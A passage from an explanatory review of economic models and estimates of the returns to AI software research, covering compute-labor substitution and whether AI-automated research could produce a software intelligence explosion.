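Laboratories learn from academic papers, competitors' products, people who change jobs, and distillation. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation.

If the rest of the field is expanding more slowly, growth inside the laboratories exaggerates the growth of all the research they draw on. Suppose half of the relevant research happens inside a laboratory and triples in a year, while the half outside grows by 30 percent. Total effort then grows by a factor of 2.15. If software also triples, r is 1.4, but calculating it from the laboratory's inputs alone would give 1. The correction is smaller if ideas from outside rarely work at the scale of the largest models.

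Rapid hiring can lower the average ability or experience of a research staff. If a laboratory triples its staff and each newcomer accomplishes half as much as a veteran, its effective labor only doubles. Headcount then overstates the growth of effort, which makes the estimate of r too low. With salaries at 30 percent of costs, however, this mistake adds only 0.12 to g_R. The bias could also go the other way, since a laboratory can attract stronger researchers once it becomes famous. Whitfill and Wu treat all labor as equal in quality. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish staff numbers by seniority and role, so that modelers could treat senior researchers and junior engineers as separate inputs.

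Another error comes from dividing growth rates from different years. The standard estimate of software progress uses language models published up to 2023, but the usual staff figures cover 2023 to 2025, when investment in the industry was rising rapidly. If software also improved faster in those years, as the newer benchmark estimates suggest, then dividing the older rate of progress by the newer growth in inputs gives too low an r. The input series are also hard to match to one another, because companies and journalists report staff numbers less often than revenue. Research takes time to show results, so Denain and Wu match each period's spending to models released one quarter later.

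### AI labor that headcount misses

Until recently, modelers could leave out K, the compute that runs AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labor before 2025, which they consider safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement, in its July 2026 launch post *GPT‑5.6*, that the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. Internal coding inference is the compute that runs AI systems writing code for OpenAI's staff.

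This share grew a hundredfold and cannot exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. It could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent, and the difference has a large effect on g_R. In log terms, a hundredfold increase is growth of ln 100 = 4.6 over the half-year. If this input averaged 1 percent of research spending, it added about 0.05 to the growth of research effort. If it averaged 10 percent, it added 0.46, almost as much as all the other inputs together would add if they were tripling every year (0.55 per half-year). Cunningham and colleagues keep g_R at ln 3 because they think the share is probably still low, and because their figure for software progress dates from 2024 anyway.

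Later figures suggest that the share has kept rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that until June the AI agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than the humans worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that the median had reached $2,400 by October. At 250 working days a year, that is $600,000 per researcher, which is comparable to a high salary (though OpenAI's own cost is presumably below its list price). The title of Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* gives the recent pace of growth.

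An hour of an agent's running time is worth less than an hour of a researcher's. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still required human intervention. Even if an agent-workday is worth only a tenth of a human one, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would add 31 percent to the labor of OpenAI's researchers. If the number of researchers had doubled while agent use rose from negligible to this level, total research labor would have grown 2.6-fold. Headcount growth increasingly understates the growth of research effort, so dividing current software progress by headcount growth gives too high an r.

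Correcting for this requires knowing what share of research spending goes to agents rather than experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share for any laboratory. OpenAI's usage figures are in list prices and running hours, neither of which can serve as the weight S_K in the formula.

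## Estimating the returns to research

Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort gives r, but only if both rates have been steady for some time. Taking logarithms of the law of motion shows why:

ln g_A = ln δ + λ · ln R − β · ln A

Differentiating with respect to time turns ln R and ln A into growth rates:

growth rate of g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

In balanced growth the left side is zero, which leaves r = g_A/g_R. If g_A is changing, an extra term remains:

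r = g_A/g_R + (growth rate of g_A) / (β · g_R)

The shortcut g_A/g_R is therefore too low while software progress is speeding up and too high while it is slowing down. The size of the error depends on β, which the shortcut cannot estimate. Suppose software and research effort both triple in a year, and the growth rate of software is rising by 20 percent a year. The shortcut gives r = 1, but the true value is 1.17 if β is 1, and 1.55 if β is 0.3.

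The error fades if research effort keeps growing at a constant rate, because the model then settles into balanced growth. The gap between the actual doubling time of software and its balanced value halves every ln 2/(λ · g_R) years. For example, suppose r is 1, with λ and β both 0.6, and research effort switches from doubling every year to quadrupling every year. Software progress speeds up only gradually, so the shortcut gives an estimate of r of 0.5 right after the switch, 0.70 a year later and 0.92 after three years. Investment in AI rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so estimates based on the following years may be too low.

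Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (*Estimating Idea Production*, 2024) recommend the shortcut only for rough calculations. They show that it also works without balanced growth if research effort keeps rising and λ is large, because software then responds quickly to extra effort. They also derive a refinement for when λ is known. For example, if λ is 1 and software has already improved a great deal, software doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, even if growth has been uneven. The refinement requires a record of research effort that goes back to the early days of the field.

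### Why the shortcut cannot separate λ from β

Steady growth makes the shortcut accurate, but it also makes λ and β impossible to estimate separately. When ln R and ln A both rise linearly, a higher λ has exactly the same effect on the fit as a lower β. If the history is consistent with r = 1.5, then λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2 fit it as well as λ = 3 and β = 2. The second pair implies a much faster acceleration once AI does all the research.

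To separate the exponents λ and β, an analyst needs periods in which effort and software moved differently, such as a hiring freeze during which software kept improving, but such periods are rare. Erdil and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a correlation of ρ between the logarithms of the two series reduces the effective sample size to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the actual size. In the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the American economy, the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers is 0.974, so 67 years of data separate λ from β only about as well as three years of uncorrelated data would.

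### What statistical estimation adds

With enough data, an analyst can fit the law of motion to the whole history instead of comparing two averages. The law has three unknowns (λ, β and δ), so the fit requires at least three periods with known growth, and a fourth to measure random variation. Erdil and colleagues compare three ways to fit the law.

- Linear regression uses the logarithmic equation above and estimates how ln g_A changes with ln R and ln A. It breaks down if the software level ever falls, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm.
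- Maximum likelihood adds random shocks to the law of motion and finds the parameters that make the observed history most probable. The results can change substantially with the kind of shock the analyst assumes.
- Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it. It works even with a single observation, but the prior then has a lot of influence on the answer.

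They first applied maximum likelihood to the American productivity data. The best estimate of r was about 0.25, a little below the 0.32 of Bloom and colleagues. To measure the uncertainty, they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. In six of them λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six, the standard error of r was only 0.056. But a statistical test could not rule out that λ is zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The estimate is therefore useful only to someone who already believes, for other reasons, that more research raises productivity.

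### The chess estimate

The chess program Stockfish has a much better record, with 255 measurements of the software level and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, so Erdil and colleagues used a model that allows for sudden jumps. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. The ratio of λ to β is the r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. They could estimate the exponents separately because the number of tests and the strength of the program did not rise in step.

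The data also contain some evidence that testing matters. A statistical test of whether λ is zero gave p = 0.004. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data, it gave the remaining 20 percent about 16 times the probability that a model in which testing has no effect did. They consider this a slight advantage that other modeling choices could overturn. People may also run more tests when progress looks promising, so progress could cause effort as well as the reverse. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but did not find one.

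Applied to the same data, the shortcut gives an r of 0.55/0.23, or 2.4, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. That is almost three times the statistical estimate, which is below one. One possible reason is that the data cover only about a decade, too short a period for growth to become balanced. By the convergence formula, the gap from balanced growth takes almost eight years to halve when λ is 0.39 and effort grows by 23 percent a year. In AI, where research effort may triple every year, the gap would halve in about one year if λ is 0.6 and in about two if λ is 0.3. The shortcut should therefore be less misleading for AI than for chess, provided that effort grows at a steady rate.

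The number of tests measures experiments run on computers, not people thinking of ideas. The estimate of 0.83 is therefore closer to a return on experiments than a return on researchers, so it is limited evidence about what would happen if AI researchers suddenly became abundant.

### Four fields with one observation each

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured research effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject and used Bayesian estimation.

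| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Period | r from the shortcut | Bayesian median of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

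All four medians are above one, but three of the intervals include values below it. The exception is SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. That estimate depends on unusually weak data. Erdil and colleagues combined the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware.

The Bayesian medians are close to the shortcut partly by design, because Erdil and colleagues chose priors that make steady growth in both effort and software the typical outcome. The method mainly adds an interval. Before the update, the 90 percent interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5, so even one observation narrows it greatly. The individual exponents remain almost unknown. For computer vision, the 90 percent interval for λ is 0.29 to 6.02, so its median of 1.41 is hardly evidence that adding researchers makes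 each one more productive.

The intervals also leave out two kinds of error. The law of motion may not fit the field, and nobody can check this with a single observation. The number of authors may also be the wrong measure of effort. The shortcut figure for computer vision implies that this number grew about 1.9-fold a year. Erdil and colleagues counted authors only if their papers fell under both computer vision and deep learning, a group that was still small in 2012 and then grew quickly. A count of everyone working on computer vision would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r.

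Bloom and colleagues had the same difficulty in other industries. They wanted to include the falling price of light but left it out because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they could not construct a series for all the relevant research.

Epoch AI, whose researchers wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data are the best. It considers an r above one very plausible for software in general, but does not see strong evidence that software progress alone could sustain an acceleration. It also notes that the vision data measure training efficiency and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs to learn a task, but neither measures how efficiently AI systems run.

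### Estimates for AI research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply these results to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from the computer vision estimate and add a rough one for algorithms of all kinds. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, so r would be about 4. They ask readers to take this figure with an "especially large grain of salt".

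They then argue that the measured gains in training efficiency leave out much of software progress. Post-training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities plausibly by another factor of two. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. Holding hardware fixed, as a software intelligence explosion requires, lowers that estimate to between 0.5 and 2.

Whitfill and Anson Ho, a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production*, later made two estimates for language models. For the first, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the same Bayesian method and counted papers that fell under both natural language processing and deep learning. The central estimate was above one and higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but the intervals were wide and overlapped.

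For the second, they applied the shortcut to OpenAI's inputs after the release of ChatGPT. Spending on compute grew 3.7-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of 1.3), and staff grew 2.3-fold (0.85). OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute 59 percent of the total. Counting only research staff and including equity raises the share to about 75 percent, so they used a middle value of 67 percent. Weighted research effort then grew at 0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85 = 1.15 a year. They put software progress at threefold a year (1.1), which makes r about 0.96. The choice of compute share hardly matters, since r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 for shares from 59 to 75 percent.

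Counting papers thus puts r above one and counting a laboratory's inputs puts it slightly below. Both estimates may be too low, because they omit outside research that may have grown more slowly. (On the other hand, Ho and Whitfill would cut all their estimates by a factor of three if research compute stopped growing.)

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden set out a full series of adjustments. They define r as the number of times software doubles when the thinking that goes into research doubles. Software counts as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

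They start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4, the only value of r in the chain that anyone estimated from data. Those data concern image recognition and the number of authors.

The first adjustment is for capability. A twofold gain in training efficiency lets a developer train a better model with the same chips, which may be worth more than doubling the number of copies of the old one. Small machine learning experiments suggest that such a gain is worth 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2, which raises r to 2.8. Applying these measurements to AI researchers far more capable than today's systems requires judgment.

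Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that suggests how much they are assuming here. Greenblatt thinks a millionfold increase in effective compute might yield 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and with significantly greater ability. If each doubling of effective compute were worth two doublings of the number of copies, a millionfold increase would be worth a trillion times as many copies. More copies and faster thinking account for a factor of about 4,000, so greater ability would have to account for a further factor of 250 million. That is possible if less able researchers can't make some discoveries at all, but no one has measured an effect close to that size.

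The second adjustment, for post-training, multiplies r by 1.45 and brings it to about 4. There is good evidence that post-training adds to progress. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single technique often had as much effect as five times more training compute. But the factor of 1.45 is a judgment, because returns to post-training may diminish quickly when the underlying model stays the same.

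The third adjustment lowers r from 4 to 3 because research compute would no longer grow. This adjustment is also a judgment, and it is much milder than Ho and Whitfill's.

The fourth adjustment accounts for hardware staying fixed. As training runs grew, researchers could look for methods that work only at the new scale, and this source of easy discoveries would disappear if hardware stopped growing. Davidson and Houlden estimate the effect by comparing two studies of image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown, who measured progress at a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7.

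Both doubling times are measurements, but attributing the entire difference to hardware scale is a judgment, since the studies also differ in methods and years covered. The correction could be much larger. In the retraining experiments of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, improvements that work equally well at any scale accounted for only about 12 percent of the growth rate of software. Multiplying by 0.12 instead of 9/16 would reduce r from 3 to less than 0.4. This correction is probably too large for a laboratory that already has enormous amounts of compute.

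The last adjustment accounts for an expected fall in returns as software approaches its physical limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can still improve by about ten orders of magnitude and that r will fall in a straight line to zero as it does, so each tenfold improvement lowers r by 0.17. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of about one such improvement every two years, they expect three by 2030. Together these lower r by 0.5, to their median of 1.2.

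The rate of improvement comes from data, but the straight line is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden admit to "a fair amount of guesswork" about the limits. They put the remaining distance at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The last step would leave r at 0.85 with 6 and at 1.4 with 16, so this guess alone can move the median from one side of 1 to the other.

The five adjustments lower r only from 1.4 to 1.2 because large corrections in opposite directions almost cancel. Together, the two upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9, and the three downward ones multiply it by 0.3. The small net change is therefore not evidence that the estimate is robust.

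Davidson and Houlden set the range, again by judgment, at 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three below and above the median. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. This puts about 58 percent of it above one, so they estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that progress accelerates once AI has taken over the research.

They also give an estimate that counts only the efficiency of running AI systems, which avoids having to estimate what greater ability is worth. They lower the initial 1.4 to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency may produce a smaller gain in running efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model. But this estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments for fixed compute, fixed hardware scale and approaching limits, which would bring r to between 0.3 and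 0.6. On these numbers, acceleration depends on greater ability being worth much more than additional copies.

### Two progress rates and two input rates

Even without adjustments, published growth rates give values of r both above and below one. For yearly progress, the table uses the rates that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for text prediction (2.7-fold) and that Ho, Denain and colleagues found for benchmark scores (sixfold). For research effort, it uses the growth of Anthropic's headcount (2.4-fold) and the cost-weighted growth of its staff and compute (4.4-fold). Each entry is the logarithm of the progress factor divided by the logarithm of the effort factor.

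| | Research effort grows 2.4-fold a year | Research effort grows 4.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves 2.7-fold a year | 0.99 / 0.88 = 1.13 | 0.99 / 1.48 = 0.67 |
| Software improves sixfold a year | 1.79 / 0.88 = 2.05 | 1.79 / 1.48 = 1.21 |

Three of the four combinations put r above one, but the four should not be weighted equally, because those that use headcount alone leave out compute. With the weighted measure, whether r exceeds one depends on which progress rate is right, and the uncertainty in either rate is large enough to change the answer. The 95 percent interval for text prediction, 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, corresponds to values of r from 0.40 to 1.24.

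## Separating compute from research labor when both grow together

The returns to research, r, describe the effect of doubling all research effort, both labor and compute. If AI systems take over research on a fixed stock of chips, however, only the labor grows. A takeoff model therefore needs to know how much of past progress came from researchers and how much from the compute they used for experiments. Historical data are poor evidence for this split because AI laboratories hired people and bought chips at the same time.

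The growth rates that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI illustrate the difficulty: 1.3 a year for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software. Suppose compute and labor combine with an elasticity of substitution of one, so that R = E^α · L^(1−α). In balanced growth the three rates must then satisfy

1.1 = r · [1.3 · α + 0.85 · (1−α)]

Both r and the compute weight α are unknown, and every value of α has an r that fits perfectly.

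| Weight on compute (α) | r | Returns to labor alone, (1−α) · r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 |

The last column shows how many times software doubles in the long run for each doubling of labor, with compute held fixed. From the top row to the bottom, r falls by only a third, but the returns to labor fall from 1.29 to zero. As with λ and β, more years of steady growth would not help separate the effects of compute and labor. An analyst needs data from years in which the balance between hiring and chip buying changed.

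With Ho and Whitfill's compute weight of α = 2/3, which they took from OpenAI's budget, r is 0.96. If AI does all the research while experimental compute stays fixed, research effort rises only with A^(1−α). Progress then accelerates only if (1−α) · r exceeds one, and here it is only 0.32.

The same correction applies to estimates based on counting papers. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central values for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Taking a third of these values gives 0.4 to 0.6, and even the highest upper limit of the three 90 percent intervals falls from 3.2 to 1.07. If the number of authors measures only labor, the correction should be larger. In the OpenAI example, crediting staff with all the progress gives 1.29, four times the 0.32 left after crediting compute with its share.

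### If better software makes experiments cheaper

Tom Davidson replies, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software would then increase both research labor and the number of experiments.

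The table compares the two versions of the law of motion, with F standing for the formula that combines experiments and labor.

| | Experiments cost as much compute as before | Experiments get cheaper in step with software |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | dA/dt = δ · F(E, c·A)^λ · A^(1−β) | dA/dt = δ · F(A·E, c·A)^λ · A^(1−β) |
| Progress accelerates in the long run, if σ < 1 | only if β < 0 | if r > 1 |
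| If σ = 1 | if (1−α) · r > 1 | if r > 1 |
| If σ > 1 | if r > 1 | if r > 1 |

The conditions on the left come from Whitfill and Wu, who find a negative β implausible because progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. On the right, A multiplies both inputs and factors out, so F(A·E, c·A) = A · F(E, c). Neither input becomes scarce relative to the other, so how easily labor replaces compute no longer matters.

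Each doubling of the software level might multiply the number of feasible experiments by 2^θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually become the scarce input, and acceleration requires θ · r > 1. For example, if r is 1.5, θ must exceed 0.67. There is reason to expect θ to differ from 1, because most experiments are training runs, while AI researchers use compute for inference, and the efficiency of the two need not improve at the same rate.

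A more serious objection is that useful experiments may have to be close in size to the largest training runs. The number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run is its research compute divided by the compute in a frontier run. Better software makes the experiment and the frontier run more efficient by the same factor, which cancels out, so θ is zero and the left-hand equation applies. A laboratory could avoid this for a while by keeping the ability of its best model fixed and training to that level with less and less compute. Its experiments would then need less compute, but it would be postponing the larger models.

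To choose between the equations, researchers would need to know how much compute it takes to discover a typical successful improvement, and how that amount changes over time. The right-hand equation is correct if the amount falls as fast as the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability, and the left-hand equation is correct if it rises with the size of the largest training runs. Tests of whether small experiments predict results at large scale would also help. Chan and colleagues call the current evidence mixed. Developers already extrapolate from very small runs, but those runs may be a poor guide to what works at the frontier.

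### Evidence from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu made what they describe as the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They avoided the problem of dividing credit for software progress by leaving software progress out of the estimate. Instead, they looked at how laboratories responded to prices. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and a company that minimizes costs will respond by using more compute per employee. The size of the response depends on σ:

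ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of computation. If computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to labor, compute per employee rises 3.2-fold at σ = 0.5, so compute's share of the budget falls. At σ = 1, compute per employee rises tenfold and the share doesn't change. At σ = 2, compute per employee rises a hundredfold and the share grows.

Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these exist, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of computation is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. They fitted the equation to 27 observations, each for one company in one year, with a separate constant for each company.

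The estimated σ was 2.58, which means that labor can easily replace compute. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version that uses the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead of the amount of compute, which they did by adding the company's training compute to the regression. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

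Both versions explain why laboratories devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. In the baseline version, compute was getting cheaper. A company that spends a larger share of its budget on something as it gets cheaper is using it in place of other things, so the inputs must be substitutes. The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which was rising because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. If a company spends a larger share on something despite its rising price, it must find that thing hard to do without, so the inputs must be complements.

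Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with parts of the data left out and with other measures of price. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Data | σ between labor and research compute | σ between labor and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
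| Price of compute adjusted for better software | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

When Whitfill and Wu include their uncertainty about the underlying data, the standard errors of the main estimates roughly double, to 0.66 and 0.42. The baseline estimate is also less stable than the near-frontier one. When estimated using only data since 2020, the period most relevant to current labs, it is less than one standard error above 1.

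The last row follows from Davidson's argument that if better software makes experiments cheaper, the effective price of compute fell faster than the price of chips. Laboratories then responded less strongly to the falling price than it seemed. If we assume that efficiency doubled every eight months, σ falls to 0.89, slightly below one. But this adjustment is valid only if the right-hand equation is correct, and in that equation σ doesn't affect whether progress accelerates.

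The near-frontier estimate has a different weakness. Because Whitfill and Wu fixed research compute at a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio actually moved. In favor of the near-frontier version, they point out that adding training compute to the regression changed σ drastically, which should not have happened if the baseline version were correct. This is suggestive at best, because if both versions are wrong, the added variable could make the estimate worse. They also acknowledge that causation could run in both directions, and that much of the variation in the data comes from a single trend, the growth of training runs.

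One reader of an early version of the paper also questioned whether labs minimize costs at all. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's research staff would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, were one, a company facing those returns should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute, yet labs spend more on compute. This could be because labs struggle to hire quickly. If hiring became harder over the decade, the estimate of σ would be biased.

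Another critic noticed that the method implies OpenAI used about $30 million of research compute in 2024, when it spent at least $1 billion. The error doesn't matter if the true amount was always the same multiple of the estimate, but that is hard to assume when the gap is thirtyfold. A third objection was that AI may supply faster and more capable researchers, whereas labs could mostly just hire more people of ordinary speed and ability. If so, the labs' past choices would understate how well AI labor can replace compute.

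The two estimates of σ are too far apart to average, and neither is solid enough to settle which equation to use.

### How low the ceiling could be

Another way to estimate σ is to borrow a value from other industries, as Epoch AI did in an argument that Forethought quotes. Inputs are complements in much of the economy, and in American manufacturing the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7, or a ρ of roughly −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that with a similar value, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

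The ceiling that ρ puts on research effort is easy to calculate. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and the formula for research effort approaches α^(1/ρ) · E. With equal weights, one unit of compute and ρ = −0.2, this is

0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32

Unlimited labor would therefore raise research effort at most about thirtyfold. At ρ = −0.4, the limit is about sixfold. Davidson has heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to limits of about twofold and a hundredfold.

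Davidson uses equal weights throughout and considers α less important than ρ. But with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on compute, the limit at ρ = −0.2 is 1.5^5, or about 7.6. If compute accounts for most of the value in current research, the limit should be much lower than equal weights imply.

He gives several reasons to think that ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. Most economic estimates measure what happens within about a year, and over longer periods labor and capital seem to replace each other more easily. Charles Jones has suggested that businesses need time to invent methods suited to a new mix of inputs, but AI researchers who think very fast might reorganize their work in weeks. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by many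 orders of magnitude. Finally, AI researchers can run the same experiment at a smaller scale, an option with no equivalent in a factory.

Davidson also finds the implied ceilings implausibly low. Any ρ below −0.3 means an unlimited number of perfect researchers could not make software progress ten times faster. He thinks they could, because they would have better ideas, stop failing experiments early, optimize every part of the code and learn more from small runs. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers, so it is informed opinion more than evidence.

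Historical data provide a stronger argument against a low ρ. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012, and research labor by three or four. If the two had begun with equal weights and ρ were −0.4, labor would now be so scarce relative to compute that a cost-minimizing laboratory would spend less than 3 percent of its research budget on compute. Compute actually takes up most of the budget. This counts heavily against strong complementarity between labor and raw compute, but much less if the true input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown in the same way.

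Davidson thinks the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. He argues that if these experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed over the past decade. But this depends on counting experiments across the whole world. A single laboratory that increases its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still put half its training compute into 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale, as it did before. If progress depends on what the leading laboratories can run, there may have been no shortage to slow it.

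Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would do little to slow the early stages of a software intelligence explosion. The ends of that range differ more than this suggests. With compute fixed and equal weights on labor and compute, a thousandfold increase in labor raises research effort 32-fold at ρ = 0 and about 10-fold at ρ = −0.2. A hundred-thousandfold increase raises it 316-fold and 20-fold, respectively. Davidson gives a tentative 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

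Some models leave this question out. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, and notes that his conditions for an explosion do not account for a shortage of compute for experiments.

### Crediting compute with everything

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines the case in the bottom row of the first table, where α = 1 and research labor has no effect. It measures AI capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

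In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the software level, and the software level depends on experimental compute. In balanced growth, software improves at r · g_E, so

growth rate of the time horizon = η · (g_C + r · g_E)

where g_C is the growth of training compute and η is the percentage rise in the time horizon from one percent more effective compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows in proportion to it. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon.

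They applied this to OpenAI's projected compute spending, whose growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, models would reach that milestone seven years later than on the simple trend.

To test their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses a single set of algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope was similar in both families, with η at about 0.45. This supports the link between training compute and capability, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't show whether better algorithms come from experimental compute or from labor. Their model relies on an assumption for that, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the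 assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion.

Their appendix adds human researchers, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. They cite Ho and Whitfill for the weights but put 0.67 on labor, whereas Ho and Whitfill put it on compute. Swapping the weights back would bring the figure closer to 50 percent, so the mistake does not affect their conclusion. The conclusion is not very sensitive to the weights anyway, because slower growth in training compute would hold back the time horizon even if experiments needed no compute.

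Strict proportionality also requires compute and the time horizon to have grown at constant rates. Chan and colleagues note that the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first but has doubled about every three months since 2024. Unless the growth rate of compute has also more than doubled, something else has contributed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a more moderate forecast, in which limits on compute somewhat slow the growth of the time horizon and extra investment in algorithms partly compensates.

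### Breaking the tie

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments in which a laboratory randomly assigns compute budgets to its researchers and measures how much each group improves the software. Random assignment would ensure that the groups with more compute did not also have better researchers or more promising projects. To estimate σ, the laboratory would also have to vary labor, for example by giving some teams four times the usual compute, some four times the usual number of researchers, and some both.

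The table shows how much a fourfold increase in researchers would then raise research effort, assuming equal weights.

| σ | Gain with the usual compute | Gain with four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.78 |

If compute and research labor are complements, extra researchers achieve more on teams that also have extra compute. A moderately sized experiment could distinguish an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 from one of 2. Distinguishing 0.9 from 1 would require measuring a difference of about 5 percent in research output, which is so erratic that the experiment would need a great many teams or much larger differences in their budgets.

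Compute is another limit. Ho and Whitfill note that only a few companies have enough compute to test whether an innovation works at frontier scale, because such a test takes as much as a frontier training run. Tests below that scale could still measure how often improvements found in small experiments continue to work at ten or a hundred times the scale, which would give some idea of θ.

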